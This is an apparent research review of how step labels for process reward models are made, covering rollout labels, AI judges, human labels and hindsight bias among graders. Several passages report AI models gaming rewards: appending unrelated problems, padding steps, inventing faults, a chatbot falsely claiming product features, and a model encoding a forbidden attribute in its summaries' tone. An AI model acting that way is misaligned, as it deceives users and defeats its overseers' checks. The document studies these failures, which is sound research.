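*Athena* gives an example in which the label depends on the completer. The problem asks for the smallest possible sum of two perfect squares that differ by 133. The partial solution wrongly factors 133 as 13 × 10. A weak completer continues with those factors and gets a fraction. A strong one abandons them when they don't give whole numbers, finds 19 × 7, and reaches the correct answer, 205. The false factorization therefore gets a bad label from the weak completer and a good one from the strong one.

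Some invented success rates show the trade-off when a single success in eight rollouts is enough for a good label:

| | Weaker completer | Stronger completer |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate after a valid step | 20% | 80% |
| Success rate after an invalid step | 2% | 20% |
| Valid steps labeled wrong | 17% | Almost 0% |
| Invalid steps labeled correct | 15% | 83% |

If 90% of the steps are valid, switching to the stronger completer cuts the total error rate from about 17% to 8%. If only half are valid, the switch raises it from 16% to 42%. Differences in the share of valid steps might therefore explain some of the disagreement between studies. In *Athena*, the large completers were 3 to 7 percentage points more accurate than the small ones, but in the noise-aware study, the 32B model was slightly less accurate than a 1.5B model specialized in mathematics (63.1% against 65.5%).

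*Athena* also offers indirect evidence that weak and strong completers make different mistakes. Among steps that two completers labeled the same way, the labels were 82.3% accurate for two weak completers, 85.6% for two strong ones, and between 93.8% and 95.2% for one of each. If a 78.2% accurate completer and an 83.4% accurate one made unrelated mistakes, we would expect about 95% accuracy on the steps where they agree. So the mistakes of a weak and a strong completer seem largely unrelated, while two completers of similar strength seem to share many of theirs. The sample is only 50 problems, but this pattern is what we would expect if weak completers mostly produce false negatives and strong ones mostly produce false positives.

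False positives are more likely when models check and revise their own work. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) points out that rollouts can still reach the right answer after an invalid step if the model corrects it later. The paper also found that the method takes a lot of compute. Labeling almost a million steps with eight rollouts each took about 23,000 GPU hours.

### Human, AI and rollout labels compared

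Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, trained the same 7B model on labels from different sources. Two datasets contained the same 860,000 solutions, one labeled using rollouts and the other by an AI judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. A third contained about 264,000 human-labeled samples from PRM800K, and a fourth used the published *Math-Shepherd* labels.

The team tested the PRMs on ProcessBench and in a best-of-eight test. The ProcessBench score combines the share of flawed solutions in which the PRM finds the first error with the share of sound solutions that it passes. In the best-of-eight test, the PRM selects one of eight solutions to each problem, and the test scores only the final answer of that solution.

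| Source of labels | Training samples | ProcessBench score | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| AI judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Rollouts (*Math-Shepherd*) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| No PRM, majority vote | None | Not applicable | 66.2% |

The first three rows rank in opposite order on the two tests. Human labels produced the best PRM for finding errors and the worst of the three for choosing answers, although the best-of-eight scores differ by only one point. None of the PRMs did better than taking the most common answer among the eight. Picking a correct answer whenever the eight included one would have scored 74.7%.

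The comparison between rollouts and the AI judge is the fairest, because only the labels differed. The human-labeled solutions were fewer, came from a different model, and covered only problems from MATH. Even so, the PRM trained on them did best on the harder Olympiad problems.

Rollout labels worked well on easy problems but poorly on hard ones. On GSM8K, the PRM trained on the 860,000 rollout-labeled solutions scored 74.0, ahead of the PRMs trained on human labels (68.2) and the AI judge's labels (60.9). On OlympiadBench it scored 19.4, against 50.7 for human labels and 39.4 for the judge's. One reason is that it passed 41.3% of the sound OlympiadBench solutions, while the PRM trained on the judge's labels passed 97.1%. This fits *SCAN*'s finding about false negatives. If completers often fail after valid steps on hard problems, a PRM may learn to treat difficulty as a sign of error.

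By contrast, the PRM trained on the *Math-Shepherd* labels was too lenient. It passed 93.8% of the error-free OlympiadBench solutions but found the first error in only 7.4% of the flawed ones. Rollout labels can therefore make a PRM too strict or too lenient, depending on the dataset.

### Why did the order reverse?

Zhang and colleagues argue that the best-of-eight test favors PRMs that tolerate bad reasoning. Suppose one candidate solution reaches the right answer through an invalid step, and another reaches a wrong answer through a mistake the PRM overlooks. A PRM that catches the invalid step will reject the first solution and may choose the second, which is scored as incorrect. A more lenient PRM may choose the first and get the point.

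This matters only if right answers with flawed reasoning are fairly common. The team took solutions with right answers from the model that wrote the candidates and had people check them. A substantial share contained errors, and the share was higher on Omni-MATH than on GSM8K, as in ProcessBench.

They also tested PRMs on the 521 ProcessBench solutions with right answers but flawed reasoning. Averaged over the four problem sets, the PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd* labels found the error in 3.8% of them, and the one trained on human labels found it in 38.2%. Both started from the same model.

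Tolerance can't be the whole explanation, because the PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd* labels was very lenient and still came last in the best-of-eight test. A PRM trained on rollout labels also has a more direct advantage, since it learns to predict whether a solution will reach the right answer, which is what this test measures. That advantage might have been larger if the team had used the last step's score instead of multiplying the step scores.

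The lenient PRM's choice is fine for someone who only wants correct answers, but a good best-of-eight score doesn't prove that a PRM can check reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues found another sign that PRMs had shifted from judging the process to judging the outcome. Four published PRMs, including the original *Math-Shepherd* model, gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. The lowest score strongly affects the ranking when developers rank solutions by the product or minimum of their step scores, so these PRMs were often choosing mainly by the answer.

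A good estimate of value should show the same pattern. A solution with a mistake in the middle can still reach the right answer, but once it states a wrong answer, its chance of success is zero. Low scores on the final step are therefore a fault only if the PRM is supposed to measure validity.

### Filtering and correcting the labels

The simplest fix in the Qwen study was to keep a solution only if the AI judge and the rollouts agreed on where the first error was. This kept about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A PRM trained on them was much better at finding errors than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as good as one trained on all the judge's labels. Best-of-eight scores hardly changed.

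The team used the same filter for the PRMs it released. The 7B version scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6% in the best-of-eight test, and the 72B version scored 78.3 and 69.3%. Both beat majority voting. The 7B version also beat the judge on ProcessBench, where the judge scored 61.2 when asked to find the errors directly, so the PRM's ability did not come only from the judge. The main drawback is that developers have to produce both kinds of label and then discard much of the data.

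*SCAN* reduces errors without an AI judge, in three ways:

- It uses only problems that the completer usually solves, where labels are more reliable.
- It gives soft labels to the two steps before the apparent first error, since rollouts often place the error slightly too late.
- It divides the success rate after a step by the completer's success rate from scratch, up to a maximum of 1, so that weak and strong completers give more comparable labels.

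The share of wrongly labeled solutions fell from 56.2% to 19.1% with Llama-3.1-8B, and from 51.8% to 29.4% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A PRM trained on 197,000 *SCAN* solutions scored 59.1 on ProcessBench, slightly above the 56.5 scored by a PRM trained on human labels. Producing the data took only 374.5 GPU hours.

The gain over human labels came from the easier problems. On OlympiadBench, the *SCAN* model scored 45.9, against 50.7 with human labels, and it passed fewer than half of the sound solutions. Leaving out problems the completer can't solve may contribute to this weakness. In a check of different error types, the PRM caught 15 of 20 calculation errors but only 9 of 20 logical errors and 10 of 20 conceptual ones.

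The noise-aware method first addresses false positives. An AI judge checks whether each successful rollout explicitly corrected the step being labeled. If so, the rollout counts as a failure for that step. A PRM then trains on the new labels. Where the PRM's score differs sharply from a label, the score replaces the label, and training starts again.

The judge's corrections raised label accuracy to only 67–71%. The PRM improved much more, with its ProcessBench score rising from 30.4 to 44.3 with the corrected labels and to 57.4 after the repeated training. In one example, a solution treats 481 as prime, although it equals 13 × 37. The original PRM scored this step 88.9 out of 100, and the final one scored it 35.8.

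Most of this improvement came from catching more errors. On OlympiadBench, the PRM found the first error in 35.8% of flawed solutions, up from 12.6%, but the share of sound solutions it passed barely changed, from 60.1% to 60.5%, so the method did little to reduce false alarms on these hard problems. A PRM that corrects its own training labels could also reinforce its mistakes, although performance improved in every round of this study.

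Other fixes address the small number of rollouts. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) shows that a good label is less reliable when only one or two rollouts succeeded, and favors solutions whose good steps have higher success rates. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* trains the PRM on the number of successes out of *N*, so that it can account for chance variation. These methods estimate value better, but they can't remove false positives that occur because the completer reliably repairs an invalid step.

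To repair the labels, Sun, Du and colleagues compared success after a step with success from scratch. They trained a PRM on 50,000 steps labeled this way. When it helped choose among 128 solutions by the small model Phi-3-mini, 57.2% of the answers were right, compared with 48.8% for *Math-Shepherd* labels and 56.2% for PRM800K. This is a good result from so little data, but the test has the same weakness as the best-of-eight test and can't show that the labels measure validity better.

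### Can an AI judge clean the labels if answers influence it too?

Agreement filtering works best when the judge and the rollout labels are wrong about different steps. Both can be wrong about a flawed step in a solution that reaches the right answer. The rollouts succeed because the error is harmless or easy to repair, and the judge may accept the step because the answer is right.

In the physics study, AI graders without a reference answer flagged only about 52% of such solutions. If a judge did equally well on 100 flawed solutions that the rollouts had labeled sound throughout, the filter would remove 52 and keep the other 48 as examples of good reasoning. The 52 wouldn't become examples of bad reasoning, because the filter discards solutions when the judge and the rollouts disagree instead of correcting their labels.

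Some developers don't check the steps in solutions that reach the right answer. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) added about 180,000 such solutions to its training data and marked every step "True". *SCAN* also accepts them unchecked if the model usually solves the problem, and the paper acknowledges that errors in these solutions go undetected.

AI judges alone probably won't fix wrong labels. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared their judgments with manual labels on solutions that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning, and found that open-source models had trouble detecting the errors.

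An AI judge may also underestimate how common the problem is. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that the reasoning and the answer very rarely disagree in solutions to MATH-500 problems. Its judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared each solution with a reference solution. Human experts, however, found errors in 18.8% of the ProcessBench MATH solutions that reached the right answer. The gap could be due to the two studies using different models to write the solutions, or to the AI judge excusing errors when the answer was right.

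The judge in the noise-aware study has an easier task, because it only has to check whether a later passage corrects an earlier one. A right answer should therefore mislead it less. But it can't catch a mistake that is never corrected. In the first cinema solution, a completer that starts after step 2 never mentions the misreading, so step 2 keeps its good label.

The 7B PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on labels filtered by a judge identified the error in 53.9% of the right-answer solutions with flawed reasoning, compared with 38.2% for the PRM trained on human labels. Removing many of the false "good" examples apparently helped, even though the judge must have missed others. The filtered PRM also had far more training data, so filtering may not explain the whole difference.

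### Does training against these PRMs make reasoning less valid?

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a reasoning model against a PRM built from rollout labels and then measured whether the model's reasoning steps became less valid. How often such PRMs damage a model's reasoning in practice is therefore unknown.

The original *Math-Shepherd* experiments measured only final answers. Reinforcement learning with the rollout-trained PRM raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Training with an outcome reward model instead raised it to 81.8% and 31.3%. The step rewards helped the model reach correct answers, but the improvement could have come from better reasoning, more errors that didn't affect the answer, or both. The noise-aware study didn't test reinforcement learning because of limited computing power.

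Models trained on rewards from other PRMs can learn to exploit them. In *ScalePRM* (2025), models trained on PRM rewards reached the maximum reward within 50 to 100 training steps. They attempted the given problem and then appended an unrelated one they could solve, which earned full reward even when the first attempt had failed. When the reward was based partly on the average step score, the model split simple arithmetic into smaller pieces, and one solution grew from 19 steps to 39. Gadetsky and colleagues found that models trained against their PRMs could end up writing only a single step.

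Neither study used a PRM trained on rollout labels, and these tricks are much cruder than a subtle invalid step. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) is more relevant. It warns that PRMs give too much credit to plausible but incorrect steps and that reinforcement learning may then strengthen bad reasoning, but it doesn't measure whether this happens.

*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) found that step rewards were associated with better reasoning. Small models trained with a reward based 90% on steps and 10% on the final answer had the highest share of logically valid solutions, at 60%. The evaluation covered only 45 questions, and the step rewards were based on agreement with reference reasoning, so the result may not hold for rewards based on rollout success.

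A direct test would be to train the same model twice, once against a PRM trained on rollout labels and once against a PRM trained on validity labels, then compare the steps that lead to right answers. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) already uses an AI judge to look for the earliest flawed step, even when the answer is right. Human experts would have to check at least some of the judge's verdicts, because a judge that is lenient when the answer is right could miss the errors that training encouraged.

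## What reduces the influence of outcomes on step labels, and at what cost?

The easiest way to stop graders from excusing errors when the answer is right is to warn them against it. Developers can also ask graders to consider how a solution might have ended differently, or hide the answer until grading is finished. Most of the evidence for warnings and for considering other outcomes comes from experiments about accidents and lawsuits, not step labels.

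### Warnings and instructions

A warning that only describes the bias does little. It made no difference in the Duluth flood experiment, and Conklin (2022) reviews similar failures in *I Knew It All Along*. In a study of patent cases, for example, people judged whether an invention had been obvious beforehand, and telling them to ignore the inventor's solution did not reduce hindsight bias.

Strongly worded instructions can reduce the influence of outcomes. In *Debiasing the Outcome Effect*, Clarkson, Emby and Watt (2002) tested instructions for people judging an auditor in a negligence case. A simple warning had only a weak effect. Outcomes had significantly less influence when the instructions stressed that using them was wrong, or that the evaluation was a serious matter. In one version, people read that it was "certainly inappropriate and unfair" to use information the auditor had not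 had.

This fits the finding by Aiyer and colleagues that most people think outcomes *should* count. Describing the bias to such people may not be enough, and they may also need to be told the rule. Instructions for step graders could therefore state plainly that a right answer is no reason to pass a false step.

Conklin suspected that warnings usually come too late, after people have learned the outcome. He had 132 online participants read about either a political rally that led to two killings or a practical joke that injured an elderly person. Half first read a warning that people overestimate the likelihood of events they know happened. Their average estimate of the likelihood of injury was 41.9%, compared with 56.0% for the others. But everyone knew about the injury, so the study can't show whether the warning removed the bias or just led people to give lower numbers.

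There is less evidence for AI graders. Yeadon and colleagues gave graders the certified answer along with a warning, but the graders caught no more of the flawed solutions with right answers than they did without the certified answer. Every prompt with the certified answer included the warning, so the graders might have done even worse without the warning.

### Considering how things could have ended differently

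Slovic and Fischhoff (1977) and Arkes and colleagues (1988) reduced hindsight bias by asking people to explain how a different outcome could have happened. Roese and Vohs also recommend considering other causal explanations. Conklin reports mixed results in legal settings. The method made no difference when practicing judges evaluated auditors, but mock jurors showed less bias after ranking the likelihood of other outcomes.

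Kneer and Skoczeń report effect sizes for three remedies in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*. In their main scenario, a farmer renovates the kitchens in her workers' lodgings instead of buying flood barriers. Either the river stays low, or a flood kills a worker and his two children. Some participants read only one ending. Others read both endings and then learned which one had happened.

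Reading both endings reduced the effect of the outcome on blame from a Cohen's *d* of 0.94 to 0.48, and on deserved punishment from 1.22 to 0.44. The outcome no longer significantly affected the estimated likelihood of a flood or ratings of negligence.

In separate experiments, some participants estimated the likelihood before learning the ending, and others read an expert's statement that the chance of a flood had been 5%. The table shows how strongly the outcome affected each rating, as Cohen's *d*:

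| Rating | No remedy | Estimated the likelihood first | Expert gave the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of a flood | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| Negligence | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Blame | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Punishment | 1.18 | 0.83 | 0.63 |

The expert's figure almost eliminated the difference in estimated likelihood, but the outcome still had a significant effect on blame and punishment. In Baron and Hershey's terms, it mostly blocked the path that runs through probability and left some of the direct path open. A remedy for hindsight bias may therefore leave some outcome bias behind. (Kneer and Skoczeń argue that people consider it proper for punishment to depend on the outcome, so that effect isn't entirely a bias.)

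A step grader could use the same idea by looking for another step that might have caused a wrong answer before blaming step 3. The grader could also ask how a false step might still lead to a right answer before excusing a suspicious one. In the first cinema solution, for example, two errors cancel. Both uses are proposals, since none of these experiments involved step labels.

### Hiding the answer, then revealing it

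Some legal scholars have proposed splitting negligence trials in two, so that jurors judge the defendant's conduct before they hear about the injury. Conklin reports mixed evidence on whether this reduces hindsight bias. Jurors can still guess that someone was hurt, because otherwise there would be no trial. Step graders can similarly guess that a solution is wrong if nearly all the solutions they receive are wrong.

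Forensic scientists have developed a more detailed procedure. *Sequential Unmasking*, a 2008 letter, proposed that DNA analysts interpret the crime-scene sample and record the result before seeing the suspect's profile, because an analyst who knows the profile may read an unclear sample as a match. Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015) extended the idea to forensic decisions more generally, under the name Linear Sequential Unmasking. Later guidance orders information by how objective and relevant it is, and by how strongly it could bias the analyst.

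A labeling project could adapt the procedure as follows:

1. **Grade without the answer.** The grader sees the problem and the solution, but no reference answer or worked solution. The batch contains enough right and wrong solutions that its makeup doesn't give the outcome away.
2. **Lock the labels.** The project saves the label for each step, the grader's confidence and a short reason for each error. The grader can't change this record.
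3. **Reveal the answer.** The grader reviews the labels with the reference answer.
4. **Store revisions separately.** The project records each changed label and the reason for the change, and keeps the original.

Locking matters because committing to a judgment doesn't protect later ones very well from the influence of the outcome. In the flood experiments, people who had estimated the likelihood first still gave higher estimates once they knew about the flood. The AI graders in the physics study also withdrew some correct flags after seeing the answer.

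Yeadon and colleagues tested the main sequence on AI graders but not human annotators, and did not train a PRM on the two sets of labels. A labeling project should copy their control by having graders reconsider a sample of solutions without seeing the answer.

Yeadon and colleagues also recommend their paired test, which changes only the supplied answer, as an inexpensive check on graders. A project could run it on a small sample and discard the resulting labels.

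### The cost of grading without the answer

Hiding the answer makes graders miss more errors. AI graders in the physics study missed roughly 35% of the solutions with wrong answers when they didn't have the certified answer, compared with about 5% when they did, based on the study's overall figures. A program can easily catch most of these misses by identifying solutions with wrong answers and sending them back for review. Finding the first false step is harder, and even graders who revised their verdicts after seeing the answer usually failed to name it.

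Withholding the answer should reduce grading accuracy most when the grader can't solve the problem. *Using AI Large Language Models for Grading in Education* (2024) examined this with GPT-4 on physics questions. The paper argues that a model that struggles with a problem can't grade solutions to it well without a mark scheme, but it calls its argument "not completely definitive", and GPT-4 is far weaker than current models.

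A developer who has both the original and the revised labels could reasonably use the revised ones when the answer is wrong, since there must then be an error somewhere, and the original ones when it is right. For right answers, this rule keeps the flags that graders would withdraw when revising, including the false alarms.

The rule's value depends on the grader. Without the answer, Qwen3-32B flagged 62% of the sound physics solutions, so keeping its original labels would add many false errors to the training data. Claude Fable 5 rarely flagged sound solutions. Its published figures imply that, among solutions with right answers, between 7 and 12 of its flags were correct and five were false alarms. For a weaker grader, deferring to the answer would usually be more accurate, as in the earlier Bayesian example. A developer could instead send the disputed solutions to an expert who hasn't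 seen the answer.

Revealing the answer also carries risks. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) found that reference solutions corrected 85% of the cases where AI graders gave too much credit, but increased the number where they gave too little. A grader with a reference may reject correct work because it doesn't match the expected form. On some multi-step problems, a deliberately altered reference solution led all five models to reject a correct response. A developer who later discovers a bad reference answer can go back to the original labels if they were kept.

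### When seeing the consequences improves feedback

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues for showing raters *more* about outcomes. It studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to produce responses that people rate highly. People usually rate a conversation as soon as it ends, before they know whether the advice was good, so a chatbot can earn a high rating by raising false hopes.

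In the main task, a chatbot advises a shopper choosing among three products. The shopper might need a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see a table of the products' features, but the shopper can't. In one example, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of the televisions had 8K resolution when none did.

Their alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), simulates what happens after the conversation. The shopper decides whether to buy, learns whether the product meets the requirement, and only then rates the chatbot. The chatbot can influence what the shopper buys but not the product's features, such as whether a television has 8K resolution. During training, Llama-3.1-70B played the shopper and the rater and simulated the outcomes.

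The team then had 200 people use chatbots trained in one of the two ways. Each person rated the chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. People who bought nothing received no new information. The utility score is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price among the suitable options divided by the price paid.

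| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

(The team measured regret by whether buyers chose to return the product.)

The two chatbots' immediate ratings were almost equal, although one was much more useful than the other. Raters who had to predict the result couldn't tell good advice from bad, but seeing the outcome helped them do so.

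This doesn't mean that step graders should see the answer, because they can read the whole derivation. The shopper, by contrast, doesn't know the features in the chatbot's table (Actor Information), and the purchase reveals some of that information.

Learning that a television lacks 8K resolution directly disproves the chatbot's claim, but a wrong final answer doesn't show which step is false. Liang and colleagues also want the chatbot to be useful to shoppers, so the consequences are part of what they are trying to measure, whereas a validity label is only meant to record whether a step is valid.

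Some solutions are more like the shopping task. If a solver writes "I ran the program and it printed 41" and the grader can't see the output, knowing whether the final answer is right may help the grader judge whether the claim is true. Seeing the output would be better, because a solver could misreport it and still reach the right answer.

Hindsight ratings can also be unfair to honest advice. Suppose the chatbot correctly says that a product's resolution isn't listed, and the shopper buys it anyway. If the product turns out unsuitable, the shopper may rate the chatbot poorly.

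### Approval based on foresight

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) reply directly to Liang and colleagues and argue against using outcomes in feedback for future, very capable AI systems. They worry that a multi-step agent will learn to use its early steps to manipulate how its later ones are scored. An outcome score may then reward a plan that no human overseer would have approved.

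In myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), an overseer judges each action by how useful it seems likely to be, and the agent learns about that action only from its own reward, not from later rewards. The overseer's approval must not depend on what happens after the action, so step labels computed from outcomes can't be used.

In one experiment, a model summarizes a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then uses only the summary to accept or reject the loan. The team built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summary. For example, it described a Welsh applicant's finances more positively than those of an otherwise identical English applicant. With MONA, nationality did not affect the model's decisions.

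The team then replaced the overseer's approval with a score based on rollouts. A fixed copy of a model completed the task from each summary, and the resulting loan decision determined the summary's reward. The model went back to hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries, and the fixed copy detected the signal.

Labels that measure value can reward something the developer has forbidden. In this case, the summary made the correct decision more likely by including nationality, which the rules prohibited. The experiment used artificial data and a task with only two steps, so it doesn't show how often this would happen with written mathematics.

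MONA has drawbacks too. An overseer can't reward a good plan that nobody recognizes as good, such as AlphaGo's "Move 37", which baffled expert Go players at first. MONA also doesn't prevent an agent from winning approval with a single misleading action, such as telling users what they want to hear. Farquhar and colleagues would address the second problem by improving oversight, while Liang and colleagues would show raters the action's consequences.

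MONA's overseer predicts whether a step will be useful, which is closer to PRM800K's question about progress than to checking whether the step is true. A developer who wants to know whether a step is valid still has to check that separately.

### Checking proofs without a reference answer

A formal proof checker removes the grader's judgment from the check itself. Someone writes the problem and the proof in a precise language such as Lean, and a program tests whether each inference follows the rules of logic. The result doesn't depend on whether anyone already knows that the conclusion is right.

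The check covers only what someone has written in the formal language. In the first cinema solution, a checker would reject the claim that 15 × 12 = 170. It would also catch the misread number of broken seats if the formal problem used the correct number, 20. But if the translation copied the solver's mistaken 10, the checker would accept it. Translation can also fill gaps in the original solution, so a valid formal proof doesn't show that every original step was sound. Many arguments in physics or medicine depend on approximations and judgments that are hard to state formally.

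Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) showed in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that AI graders can also learn to check ordinary written proofs without a reference solution. They collected 17,503 proof problems, and mathematicians scored a sample of model-written attempts, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to one with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to a fundamentally flawed one. The grader learned to list a proof's faults and predict the mathematician's score.

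In proof problems, a correct final statement doesn't help a grader tell a good attempt from a bad one, because the problem already states what the solver has to prove and both attempts can end with it. Graders can still be too lenient. Shao and colleagues observed that models trained with rewards for final answers often accepted proofs with obvious logical flaws.

Their first training method had another weakness. If the experts gave a proof 0.5 because of a gap, the grader could also predict 0.5, blame an imaginary algebra mistake and receive full reward. The team therefore trained a second grader to check whether the reported faults were real and justified the score. They multiplied the rewards:

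```
reward = format × (1 − |predicted score − expert score|) × quality of the criticism
```

The format term is 1 if the response has the required form. An invented fault can now reduce the reward to zero even if the predicted score is right. The second grader's average rating of the criticism rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores were no less accurate. This check targets the same kind of invented fault that graders reported in the physics study.

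Later, the team labeled new proofs automatically. The grader examined each proof several times, and other checks tested whether the faults it reported were real. The proof received the lowest score that enough confirmed reports supported, or a 1 if no examination found a real fault. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labeling. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgments but give no figure.

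The final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the scores don't depend on the AI grader's verdicts. These results show that a model can learn to write excellent proofs from this kind of feedback, but they measure the grader's accuracy only indirectly.

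The method doesn't directly provide step labels, because the grader gives one score to the whole proof. The grader's list of faults could help a developer locate the first bad step, but the team did not test this use. The method also takes a lot of computation, with 64 separate checks for each candidate proof in the competition tests. Its standard is stricter than ProcessBench's, since omitted details can halve the score even if the proof is still valid. A developer who wanted similar graders for physics or medical reasoning would need experts to score examples from those fields, preferably without seeing the answers.
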